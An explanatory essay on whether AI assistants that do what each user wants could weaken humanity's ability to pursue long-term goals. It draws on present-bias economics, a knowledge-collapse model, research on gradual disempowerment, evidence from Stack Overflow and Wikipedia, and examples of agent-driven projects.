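# Would aligned AI assistants make humanity less able to pursue long-term goals?

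## What the question asks

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and acts on them by answering, drafting, searching, booking or planning for the user. The question is whether humanity as a whole might become worse at projects that need years of effort, even if assistants always gave each person what they asked for. Much of the research on AI assistants instead concerns ones that fail their users or work against them.

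Suppose Joan, a bus driver, wants to write a history of her town's trams. Her assistant drafts a good outline in a minute. Over the following year it catches an unexpected rise in her internet bill, starts a $300 refund on a television, and rearranges the shifts at a volunteer event she runs. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's December 2026 announcement, includes all three chores as work for "dots", assistants that take on continuing responsibilities and look for ways to help before the user asks. When Joan comes home tired in the evening and wants something to watch, the assistant finds her something she likes. When the book comes up, she says "next week", and the assistant leaves it until then. At the end of the year the book is still an outline. No request went badly, and Joan would still tell a friend that she most wanted to write the book.

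An assistant could instead transcribe the old council minutes and help Joan finish her book by spring. Either way, her tram history matters mainly to her. The larger question is what happens if a billion people live like this, and the unfinished projects include apprenticeships, research programmes and flood defences.

A billion is roughly the current number of users. OpenAI reported more than a billion active users in July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). By December, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, and roughly one in twelve of them paid (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). Paying users can now hand over continuing chores like Joan's. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes an agent that works across a person's apps and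 files for hours and returns finished documents.

### What counts as aligned

"Aligned" has a narrow sense and a wide one, and the answer depends on which is meant. In the narrow sense, an aligned assistant reliably does what its user wants, without hidden aims of its own. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes an assistant as aligned with a user if it benefits the user when asked, in the way the user expects.

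They then argue that full alignment also takes in the developer and society at large. On their account, an assistant is misaligned if it favours one party disproportionately at another's expense, or if it harms the user or society while benefiting nobody, as in long-term cognitive deskilling. An assistant that eroded its users' skills would then be misaligned by definition, which would settle the question in advance. The narrow sense is more useful here because it leaves open whether doing what each user wants is good for users, or for everyone else.

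### Immediate, considered and idealised preferences

"What the user wants" is also ambiguous. Joan's immediate preference is what she wants at the moment of asking, as shown by a request, a click or a rating. Tonight she wants to watch a film. Her considered preference is what she wants on reflection, including for her own habits and future. She would like to be someone who writes on weekday evenings. Her idealised preference is what she would want if she were fully informed and reasoned without error. If she knew how few people would read the book, she might drop it and learn an instrument instead. Joan can report her considered preference if asked, but nobody, including Joan, can observe her idealised one.

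The distinction condenses a longer list in Gabriel (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, of six things an AI system might follow: instructions, expressed intentions, the preferences that behaviour reveals, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, the person's interests, and moral values. He found problems with each. Behaviour is a poor guide because people act out of addiction or ignorance, heavily discount the future, and learn to want less when they have had little. Informed preferences avoid some of these errors, but whoever builds the system must then apply a corrective filter to people's actual choices. The filter may not help much, because on David Hume's view of reason, a perfectly informed and logical person can still want something self-destructive.

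*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead treats preferences as layered, running from momentary urges through practical goals and longer commitments to abstract values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what someone values and should not itself be the target of alignment. On that view, even Joan's considered preference is only evidence of what she values. That seems right as far as it goes, since what she says about her writing habits on a Sunday afternoon may partly reflect how she wants to appear.

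Researchers have begun to test how assistants handle conflicts between what users want now and their long-term goals. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) introduced GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 scenarios across 100 domains such as health and finance. Each scenario gives a fictional user a long-term goal and a strong preference that gets in its way. A language model wrote the details, so the set is evidence that such conflicts are easy to describe, but little evidence of how often real users have them.

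### How training favours the moment

Commercial assistants learn their manner largely from human judgements of single answers, through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text. They have it write two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better, or collect ratings from conversations. A second model, the reward model, then learns to score answers so that the ones people preferred tend to score higher. A common rule converts the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores predict an even split among judges, and a one-point gap predicts that about 73% would pick the higher-scoring answer. Finally, the developers adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher.

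In this chain, people judge an answer minutes after it is given. A person comparing two film suggestions for Joan can tell which is better, but cannot know about the book. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that the method therefore assumes that the answer people like best on the spot is also a good guide to what will serve them, and everyone else, in the long run. They call relying on this assumption "alignment myopia".

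This makes a model more likely to serve immediate preferences, but does not force it to. Developers also write rules that the model must follow, which Gabriel and colleagues regard as an essential part of the process. Developers can also tell raters to reward an answer that asks about the book. Denton and colleagues do not treat training as the only cause of the long-term harms they fear.

### Present bias

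Joan's own psychology does part of the work. Present bias means giving extra weight to costs and rewards that arrive now, so that people make plans and then put them off. The standard way of writing it, which Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, call the most commonly used model of its kind in behavioural economics, is:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is today's pleasure or pain, u₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. The factor δ (delta) represents ordinary patience and shrinks rewards a little more for each day of waiting. The factor β (beta) represents the bias toward today and shrinks everything after today by the same proportion. When β equals 1, there is no bias.

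Joan has a task that takes 6 units of effort on the day she does it and brings 8 units of benefit later. Her β is 0.6 and her δ is 1. When she plans the task in advance, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so β shrinks both. The task is worth 0.6 × (8 − 6) = 1.2, and she puts it in her diary. On the day itself, the effort counts in full but β still shrinks the benefit, so the task is worth 0.6 × 8 − 6 = −1.2. She moves it to the next day, which makes it worth 1.2 again.

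This happens to every task that takes an amount of effort between β times the benefit and the full benefit, here between 4.8 and 8. Tasks that take less effort get done, and those that take more were never worth doing.

The cost in this model is relative to whatever else the person could be doing (in Ericson and Laibson's example, someone compares exercise with a nap). Suppose an evening of writing costs Joan 4 compared with an ordinary evening. On the day, writing is worth 0.6 × 8 − 4 = 0.8 to her, so she writes. If her assistant makes the alternative evening better by 2, the cost of writing rises to 6 and she puts it off, even though the writing is no harder.

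*Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) models a project with two stages, each requiring immediate effort, that brings no benefit until both are complete and then a steady benefit forever. In the model, people who fully foresee their own bias never start a project without finishing it, but those who don't, whom economists call naive, can complete the first stage and then intend every day to finish tomorrow.

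In the model, a wholly naive person with δ close to 1 does a stage today only if (1 − β) times the effort it takes is less than β times the benefit she loses by waiting one more day. At β = 0.6, the effort must be less than 1.5 times that daily benefit. If the finished book would be worth 1 unit a day to Joan, she writes an outline that takes 1 unit of effort but not chapters that take 6.

O'Donoghue and Rabin found that, for a given total effort, people are least likely to procrastinate when the stages of a project take about equal effort, and that the projects people begin and then abandon are those with an easy start and a hard finish. They also found that naive people tend to choose such projects when they can. For example, someone who prefers ease now and has twelve hours of work to split over two days, with a limit of eight hours a day, would favour doing four hours on the first day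 and eight on the second.

An assistant can make people either more or less likely to finish a book. The model predicts that people will abandon more outlines if the assistant makes only outlining easier, but will finish the book if it also brings the effort of writing the chapters below the threshold.

How closely people fit the formula depends on what they are choosing. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) studied the same subjects' choices about money and about real effort, and found very limited inconsistency over money but considerably more present bias over effort. Long projects mostly require effort, so the model is more relevant to Joan than the older experiments with cash suggest.

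This behaviour may not be a mistake. O'Donoghue and Rabin treat it as an error, a short-term feeling that the person disagrees with at every other moment of her life. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present focus" for the wider pattern because "bias" implies a mistake. Someone who takes an immediate reward because a promised one may never arrive is choosing sensibly, and a tired bus driver who watches a film may be too.

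### What a society could lose

Collective capacity is a society's ability to choose a long-term goal, sustain the effort, keep the needed skills and knowledge, and coordinate. A town that wants a flood barrier in twenty years needs all four. Its people have to decide that they want the barrier more than the other things the money could buy. They have to keep paying for it and taking part through years without visible progress. They need someone who can design the barrier and someone who remembers where the water came in last time. And the farmers upstream, who want the barrier built elsewhere, have to reach an agreement with the shopkeepers.

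A skill belongs to the person who has it, but part of what a community knows is general knowledge, which is useful to everyone and builds up as a by-product of individuals' learning. An engineer who works out why a pump failed and writes it up for colleagues adds to this knowledge without having set out to. Denton and colleagues relay a worry, which they present as researchers' speculation, that people who get answers on demand may learn less and also contribute less to this shared knowledge.

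A fall in any of these could have different causes that look alike from outside. If Joan stops writing, she may have lost the ability to write. She may have lost the will, but could still write if a publisher set a deadline. Or she may no longer need to write, because the assistant turns her notes into chapters that she is happy to put her name to.

Ability, will and need can be tested separately. Taking the assistant away for a month would show whether Joan still has the ability, provided she has a reason to try. Offering her a deadline or a fee would show whether the problem was a lack of will. The test for need is whether the book she produces with the assistant is good and is the one she meant to write.

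Of the three, no longer needing an ability is the easiest to welcome, and most people feel no loss at being unable to shoe a horse. But it requires that the assistant stay available and that someone be able to tell when its work is wrong. Denton and colleagues see an irony in the second requirement, since heavy use may wear away the expertise people need to supervise the system.

### Whether capacity will fall, and whether assistants should resist

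The title question is a factual one about whether humanity's collective capacity to pursue long-term goals will fall if aligned assistants spread. Relevant evidence could include what people do with the hours they save and how long they keep at a hard problem after an assistant has helped them. Joan's story is not evidence. Even if a billion people had stories like hers, the flood barrier might still be built, because a society can compensate for its members' weaknesses, as societies have always had to.

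Whether assistants should resist is a moral question, and a finding about capacity would not settle it. Gabriel argues more generally that facts about what people choose or believe do not establish what AI ought to do. Even if the fall is real, an assistant that declined to find Joan a film until she had written a page would be interfering with an adult's evening for her own good, which is paternalism unless she had agreed to it. Gabriel and colleagues raise the related concern that a person who depends on a benevolent assistant to steer her towards what she truly desires may no longer be sure that her life is under her own control. An assistant built to protect people's capacity to run long projects could therefore end up partly running those projects itself.

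The two answers can also differ in the other direction. Joan might still want an assistant that asks about the trams even if humanity remains just as able to pursue long-term goals.

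## The case that helpful assistants reduce what people can achieve together

Training on immediate judgements and competition for users both favour assistants that give people what they want on the spot.

People use helpful assistants to avoid effort. An engineer whose pump fails before a storm can spend the night taking it apart, or she can describe the symptoms to an assistant and learn in a minute which valve to replace. Asking is the sensible choice, and she would still think so a week later.

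With the assistant, she gets the pump running but doesn't post a note. If she had spent the night working it out herself, she would have learned how this kind of pump wears out, shown her apprentice, and perhaps posted a note that saved an engineer in another town a night of work.

The loss from the missing note is what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit to others that the person making a decision has no reason to count. The engineers who would have read the note do not know that it is missing, so they cannot complain or offer to pay for it. If millions of people make the same sensible choice, everyone has less shared knowledge to draw on, including for projects, such as a flood barrier, that no one can complete alone.

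This loss does not depend on how developers train assistants. An assistant that served only considered preferences, not passing ones, would still help the engineer get her pump running by midnight, because that is a considered preference. A developer could in principle redesign Joan's assistant so that she finishes her book, but the engineer has no present bias or other failing of her own for a redesign to correct.

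### Three explanations of what goes wrong

Denton and colleagues, who coined "alignment myopia", blame the training signal. They compare assistants with recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media and video sites. Platforms first tuned these programs for clicks and likes, found that those signals diverged from users' longer-term interests, and moved to longer-term measures. But the new measures mostly tracked whether people kept coming back, which addicted users also do. Denton and colleagues want developers to use evidence of how people fare over months and years. They admit that such studies are hard to run at scale, and that a change in someone's life is hard to trace to a particular behaviour of a model.

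Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that following people's intentions is itself the problem, because an assistant that tries to satisfy intentions can change them. They define agency as having several worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and being able to achieve them. They propose scoring every action twice, once for how well it serves what the person wants and once for its effect on the future goals of everyone it affects. The second score includes an extra penalty if any goal becomes harder to reach, so that a large gain on one goal cannot simply offset the loss of another.

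The paper illustrates the danger with a simulation. A simulated person chooses 10,000 times among four options that start out equally good on average. Random outside influences push the value of each option up and down, and the person keeps choosing all four. The simulation then adds an AI that recommends whichever option it expects the person to value most, and each recommendation raises that option's value by 1/200 of the size of the random influences. Eventually the person chooses the same option almost every time.

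Such a small nudge can matter because it always pushes in the same direction. Ten thousand random pushes of size 1 mostly cancel, leaving a net drift of about 100, while ten thousand nudges of 0.005 add up to 50. But the simulation assumes that recommendations make people value things more, and it includes nothing to counteract that effect. If an assistant suggested a film to Joan every night, she would probably tire of films. The simulated person also ends up with more reward than before, so abandoning options is a loss only if keeping them open matters for its own sake or the person will need them later.

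*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) locates the problem in institutions. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well both because people control them explicitly, such as by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need human labour and cooperation to function. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. A town council that depends on residents' taxes and work has a reason to keep their homes dry, even if the councillors don't care about them.

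Governments have reason to serve their citizens partly because they depend on their work and taxes. That reason weakens if AI does the work and its profits pay the taxes. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to those that do not. Because firms and students expect automation, they invest less in human skills, which makes automation more attractive. Kulveit and colleagues think that explicit control, such as voting, would weaken too, because those who gain economically can spend their gains on influencing politics and culture. They conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

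Pensioners are a partial counterexample. States need little labour from them and still spend heavily on them, which suggests that votes and affection account for some of the support that Kulveit and colleagues attribute to economic need. But workers who expect to grow old have their own reason to support this spending, and no state has yet had to serve a whole population whose labour it did not need.

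The three arguments differ on how much a perfectly obedient assistant would help. Denton and colleagues think it could help a good deal, provided it followed people's long-term wishes. Mitelut and colleagues think it would gradually narrow what people wish for. Kulveit and colleagues think it would not address the danger, which comes from companies and governments needing less from people. The predicted losses also differ. Residents of a town could lose their influence over the council without losing their engineering skills, or lose those skills and still have the vote.

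*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) imagines an AI far more intelligent than people that acts in humanity's best interests. People would hand over their decisions because deciding for themselves gave worse results. They would end up like adults under a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone a court considers unable to make them. Krook assumes that no benefit could compensate for this. Anyone who accepts that assumption can object to such an AI without evidence that projects would fail. Someone who mainly wants a flood barrier built would need that evidence to be persuaded.

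### A model of knowledge collapse

None of these authors estimates when a loss of shared knowledge would stay small and when it would lead to further loss. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built an economic model to find the conditions for each outcome.

The model divides what a person needs to know into general knowledge, such as how pumps work, and context-specific knowledge, such as what is wrong with a particular pump. The two are complements, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. The model uses an extreme version of this, in which context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge. For example, a doctor may see every symptom and still be unable to treat a disease that nobody understands.

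The same effort produces both kinds, but the engineer takes her pump apart only to find the fault. What she adds to the shared stock is too small to affect her.

In the model, AI advice is context-specific knowledge, which substitutes for people's own effort. If an assistant tells an engineer what is wrong with a pump, she has less reason to find out for herself. General knowledge has the opposite effect, because the more engineers know about pumps, the more useful an hour spent examining a particular one becomes. When people make less effort, the shared stock of general knowledge shrinks, so the next group has less reason to make an effort.

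This simplified illustration uses made-up numbers, not the paper's own equations. X is the community's stock of general knowledge. The community keeps 80% of it each period, because some knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. If people make an effort, they add 2 to X. The AI has an accuracy, a, between 0 and 1, and leaves 1 − a of each problem for people to solve. A larger X makes effort more rewarding, and people make the effort only if X × (1 − a) is at least 4.

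Suppose a is 0.5 and X is 10. Then X × (1 − a) is 5, so people make the effort. They keep 8, add 2 and return to 10, and this can go on forever. A community that starts at 7 gets only 3.5, so its people don't make the effort, and its stock falls to 5.6, then 4.48, and on towards zero. A stock of 8 is the dividing line between communities that make the effort and those that don't.

If the AI improves to 0.7, even a stock of 10 gives only 3. Nobody makes the effort, and the stock falls to 8, then 6.4, then 5.12. Yet the first people to use the better AI may like it, because they get more accurate advice, skip the effort and still have a stock of 10 to draw on.

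### The full model

In the full model, each person makes two estimates, one of a general quantity that everyone faces and one of a quantity particular to her. If both fall within 1 unit of the truth, her decision succeeds. The authors measure knowledge as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error (its average squared size). A precision of 1 gives a 68% chance of landing within 1 unit, and a precision of 4 gives 95%. Write P for this chance, X for the precision of general knowledge and Y for the precision of her context-specific knowledge. In the simplest version, her payoff is:

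U = P(X) × P(Y) − eᵅ/α

Here e is her effort, and α, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply its cost rises. The authors also allow general knowledge to have some value alone. Her context-specific precision is a sum:

Y = y₀ + ke + τ

The first term is what she already knew, the second is what her effort adds, and τ (tau) is the accuracy of the AI's advice.

Suppose a person's effort would raise Y, the precision of her context-specific knowledge, from 1 to 4. Her chance of getting the context-specific part right would rise from 68% to 95%. If the AI has already brought her to 4, the same effort takes her to 7 and raises her chance only from 95% to 99%. She gains 4 percentage points instead of 27, so she makes less effort. Her gain is also multiplied by P(X), the chance of getting the general part right. The 27 points are worth about 26 to her if P(X) is 95%, but only about 8 if it is 30%.

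The stock of general knowledge then changes according to a law of motion:

Xₜ₊₁ = 1 / [D + 1/(Xₜ + cNe)]

X measures how precise people's shared general knowledge is, and equals 1 divided by the variance of their error. It depends on how many people pool what they learn (N), how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields (c), and how far the world drifts between one period and the next (D). If X starts at 4 and everyone's effort together adds 1, X rises to 5 and the variance is 0.2. Drift then adds 0.05 to the variance, making it 0.25, which brings X back to 4. If effort adds only 0.5, X ends the period at 3.67. With this much drift, X can never end a period above 20, however hard people work, because something always needs relearning.

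A stock that reproduces itself, like the stock of 4 in this example, is a steady state. Which steady states exist depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when the reward for a little more effort changes by 1%. The critical value of this elasticity in the model is also 4.

When X is very small, P(X) is roughly proportional to its square root, so if X falls to a hundredth of its size, the reward for effort falls to a tenth. The effort needed to keep X from shrinking further is proportional to X squared, so it falls to one ten-thousandth. If the elasticity is exactly 4, people's effort also falls to one ten-thousandth. If it is below 4, their effort falls by less and a small stock recovers, while if it is above 4, their effort falls by more and the stock shrinks to nothing.

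If the elasticity is below 4, any community that starts with some general knowledge settles at the same healthy level, though a more accurate AI lowers that level. If the elasticity is above 4 and the AI is not too accurate, a community settles at either a high stock of general knowledge or none, depending on whether it starts above or below a threshold. A more accurate AI raises the threshold, and past a certain accuracy the community loses its general knowledge wherever it started. The authors call this "knowledge collapse". The AI's advice is still accurate, but it is worthless because nobody has the general knowledge to go with it.

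An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means that halving the reward for effort would cut effort to a sixteenth of its previous level. That seems implausible for a qualified engineer at work, but less implausible for someone deciding whether to answer a stranger's question for free.

More accurate AI advice can leave a community worse off without causing it to collapse. Under a mild condition on how much people know to begin with, Acemoglu and colleagues find that long-run welfare peaks at a limited level of accuracy and falls beyond it, whether the elasticity is above or below 4. Once advice is already good, improving it helps each person less and less, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm. In some cases, the best level of accuracy could be zero.

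### Deliberately limiting accuracy

The paper's most controversial result is that a regulator can raise long-run welfare by making an AI's advice worse when the AI's accuracy is above the best level. In the model, the regulator does this by "garbling" the advice, which means adding random noise to each recommendation. If general knowledge has already fallen too far, the best policy is to first block the advice altogether, so that people have to learn for themselves and rebuild that knowledge. The regulator then allows the advice back with a permanent cap on accuracy.

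In the simplified illustration, an AI with an accuracy of 0.7 had reduced the stock of knowledge, X, from 10 to 5.12. If the community switches the AI off at that point, a is 0 and people make the effort whenever X is at least 4. The stock climbs to 6.10, 6.88, 7.50 and then just over 8, when the community can safely bring back an AI with an accuracy of 0.5. But if the community waits two more periods before acting, the stock falls to 3.28, which is below 4, and even a complete ban no longer helps. The paper's policy likewise works only if enough knowledge is left for people to recover without AI.

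The calculation uses average welfare over an endless future to compare policies, so the welfare of people living through a ban of any finite length doesn't affect the result. A patient who needs the advice during those years would weigh the ban differently.

The cap also leaves little room for error. In very large communities where collapse is possible, the ratio of the best accuracy to the accuracy that causes collapse approaches 1/α. Collapse requires α to be below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80% of the accuracy that causes collapse. A regulator who set the cap 25% above the best accuracy would cause collapse. Since nobody knows the real numbers, that seems a strong reason to set the cap below the model's optimum.

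In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) think a general cap on accuracy is politically infeasible. No company wants to make its own product worse while competitors improve theirs, and accuracy has too many dimensions for governments to agree on a limit or check that others respect it. They think limits are more feasible within particular professions, several of which already restrict how people may give advice.

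An easier remedy to accept is to raise N, so that more people pool what they learn. In the model, this always increases welfare and makes collapse less likely. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, cites public forums, professional networks, open repositories and internet search as examples of good pooling. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that assistants could produce more public knowledge from the same effort by turning one-off repairs into reusable documentation.

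### How much depends on the assumptions

Nobody has measured the elasticity that determines whether collapse is possible. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely, because licences, legal liability and reputation keep doctors, lawyers and engineers learning even when a machine answers well. They propose comparing workplaces that adopt assistants at different times and counting what people contribute publicly. They note that this would measure only the short-run response, while collapse depends on habits that take years to change. Even if the elasticity is low, the milder result that more accurate advice can lower welfare would still hold.

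The model treats everyone in a period as identical, and each person lives for only one period. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that this leaves out older experts whose main activity is passing on knowledge. Robbins draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who found that about a third of adult women in every human population studied are past childbearing age and still productive. Hawkes linked their help to the evolution of long human lives. Older experts don't teach in order to solve an immediate problem, so an AI that solves it doesn't remove their motive. If even a few of them keep adding to the stock of knowledge, zero is no longer a steady state.

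This is mathematically correct, but the loss can still be large. Suppose that in the simplified illustration older experts add 0.4 each period whatever happens. If everyone else also makes an effort, the stock could reach 12. But at an accuracy of 0.7, 12 × 0.3 is 3.6, so the others stop and the stock falls towards 2, which is better than zero but only a sixth of what the community had. If today's apprentices learn less because an assistant finds the faults for them, there may also be fewer older experts in thirty years, and their steady contribution will shrink too.

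Acemoglu and colleagues reach a similar result when they add a fixed inflow of general knowledge from synthetic data, meaning data that AI systems generate. This inflow turns the outcome with zero general knowledge into one with a low but positive stock. A larger inflow raises the stock, but more accurate AI advice still lowers it. They think the inflow is most valuable where a computer can check the results, as in games or formal proofs. Where results go unchecked, training on a model's own output can make the information worse.

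AI that makes discoveries is a more serious challenge to the model. The model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which Kallel and El Louadi consider its most vulnerable assumption. They cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use. AI systems now also prove new theorems. The synthetic-data extension allows for such contributions but holds them fixed as advice becomes more accurate. Both come from the same AI models, so they will probably rise together. If discoveries grow fast enough, general knowledge can increase even while people learn less. This would be enough for the flood barrier only if people, or AI systems they can rely on, can understand the discoveries and apply them to the town's river.

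The sharp line between general and context-specific help is also artificial, because real assistants explain how pumps work as readily as they find the fault in one. Acemoglu and colleagues leave this out of their basic model because they assume that people already share general knowledge well without AI. In an extension, they let AI improve the pooling of knowledge as its advice gets more accurate. General knowledge still vanishes when the advice is very accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough, and pooling has to improve faster when effort is more elastic. Their reasoning implies that an assistant would encourage learning if it explained why this kind of pump fails, but discourage it if it only named the faulty valve.

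Other researchers have reached pessimistic results with different models. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a model by Baumann and colleagues in which people choose between making an effort and using an AI that becomes less beneficial as more people use it. Welfare in this model can fall below its pre-AI level. The paper also describes work by Collins and colleagues on Rogers' paradox, a result from anthropology that easy copying does not necessarily make a population better off, because copiers depend on others to keep learning. In their version, people escape the paradox if they relearn for themselves when a copied answer fails, which requires them to notice the failure and still know how to learn.

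Past fears about new technologies give some reason to doubt this argument. As Kallel and El Louadi recall, Plato's Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful, and people later had similar fears about the printing press and the internet. Societies adapted each time. The comparison is imperfect, because books stored and spread the results of reasoning, while an assistant can do the reasoning itself. In the model, a book about pumps would give the engineer more reason to examine hers.

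### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Acemoglu and colleagues cite two websites as evidence that AI has already harmed shared knowledge, though they present no data of their own. The first is Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer questions in public. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) argued that private conversations with ChatGPT were replacing these public exchanges, especially for programming languages on which the AI had more training data. In the 2024 published version, they estimated that activity fell by 25% relative to comparable sites within six months of ChatGPT's release.

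The size of the fall on Stack Overflow is uncertain. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, point out that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites means attributing to AI the effects of anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow. Another study, which made comparisons within the site, put the average fall at 14%.

Ibrahim and Zaki counted posts in 26 Reddit communities where people seek practical information, such as legal or technical advice, and in 90 hobby communities whose posts AI can less easily replace. Posts in the advice communities rose by about 5% relative to the hobby communities in the six months after ChatGPT's release, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. They also checked whether AI-written posts were hiding a fall in human-written ones, and found too few to hide even the smallest decline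 that earlier research had reported for Reddit.

They then ran the same analysis on 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found apparent effects as large as those in the earlier studies, because activity in different kinds of community was already diverging. In groups where people ask questions out of curiosity, posts fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but they had been falling at about that rate for years. This is good evidence against the idea that ChatGPT caused a general decline in people asking each other for help. However, the main comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used AI, and it doesn't show that programmers behaved like everyone else.

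The evidence that AI replaced some questions is more direct for programming. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI to grade the difficulty of 54,600 Python questions posted on Stack Overflow from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 6.7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The fall in basic questions was concentrated in popular topics, on which an AI would have had plenty of training data. The same analysis of topics for 2019 to 2022 showed no similar shift, which makes an older trend a less likely explanation.

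How worrying this is depends partly on how useful the easy questions were. Many were probably close to questions the site had already answered, and losing those takes little away from shared knowledge. If programmers still discuss hard problems in public, the most valuable contributions may continue. But these figures are shares of a shrinking total, so there are more advanced questions than before only if the site still receives at least 28% as many questions as it used to.

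Easy questions may also have been how beginners joined. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises research finding that the decline was mostly among newer users, while experienced contributors stayed active. This fits Robbins's view that AI does not affect experts' motives, but it also fits the worry that too few newcomers will replace those experts.

Kallel and El Louadi also note that the reasoning may have moved to private chats and company documents rather than disappeared. A solution in someone's private chat is effectively lost to other programmers unless the assistant's developer trains on those chats and the assistant passes on what it learned. The assistant would then be pooling knowledge, which makes collapse less likely in the model. Counting public questions cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

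The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. Acemoglu and colleagues write that people read and create fewer articles in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. They cite *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), which Acemoglu and Ozdaglar co-wrote. The study supports the claim about reading, since articles that resemble ChatGPT's output lost views compared with other articles. It describes the trend in editing as "suggestive, though inconclusive".

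*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared Wikipedia in six languages spoken mainly where ChatGPT was available with Wikipedia in six languages spoken mainly where it was not. It found no significant drop in reading or editing, though growth may have been slower where ChatGPT was available.

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported about 8% fewer human page views than in the same months of 2024 and attributed the fall to generative AI and AI search summaries, according to Pew Research Center. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the Foundation's warning that fewer visits may lead to fewer volunteers and donors. People who read an AI's summary of an article may learn as much as they would from the page, but they don't see the edit button that would let them correct the article.

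## The case that assistants let people pursue more long-term goals

Optimists agree that people use assistants to avoid effort, and they see this as the main benefit. They argue that many long projects fail because nobody has the time or energy to finish them. An assistant that does the work should therefore let people finish more projects, even if each person works less.

### AI as a supply of effort

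The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody could show whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. The question became one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and stayed open for about 90 years.

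In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with about 10,000 AI agents, which found the answer in 88 hours, according to its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The agents proved that a smooth force can stir a still fluid into a vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. Another model then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they worked 880,000 hours, about as many as 440 people work in a year. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a mathematician's, but no university could have put 440 mathematicians on one problem for a year.

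A more ordinary example is Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. It has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language that leaves much of the memory management to the programmer, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. But Sumner estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that translating Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig by hand would have taken three engineers about a year.

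With AI agents it took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of computing at public prices. Sumner spent three hours working out translation rules with Anthropic's Claude, tried them on three files, and then set up to 64 copies of Claude to work on all 1,448. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it and two others looked for faults. The first full draft produced about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through in about twelve hours, mostly overnight. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who has an interest in the story but published the code and the faults.)

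Those errors are a good example of a hard final stage, which is where people abandon projects in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model. The agents got through it without anyone having to stay enthusiastic for a year. An optimist can reasonably say that a society needs less persistence if its projects take days.

### Projects people would never have started

People also attempt different projects when the work takes less effort. Sumner says of doing the rewrite by hand, "We never would've done that." The team would have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features for a year, so it would probably have lived with the crashes instead.

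A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Ten people would each like to write a local history, which would be worth 1 unit to the first person, 2 to the second, and so on up to 10. If writing a book takes 8.5 units of effort, only the last two write one, and their combined gain after subtracting effort is 2. If an assistant reduces the effort to 3.5, seven people write books and their combined gain is 24.5. Of the extra 22.5, 10 comes from saving effort for the two who would have written anyway, and 12.5 comes from the five new authors.

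This assumes that the assistant doesn't also improve the alternatives to writing. If it improved them by 5 units, the cost of writing would go back up to 8.5 and the five new authors would no longer write.

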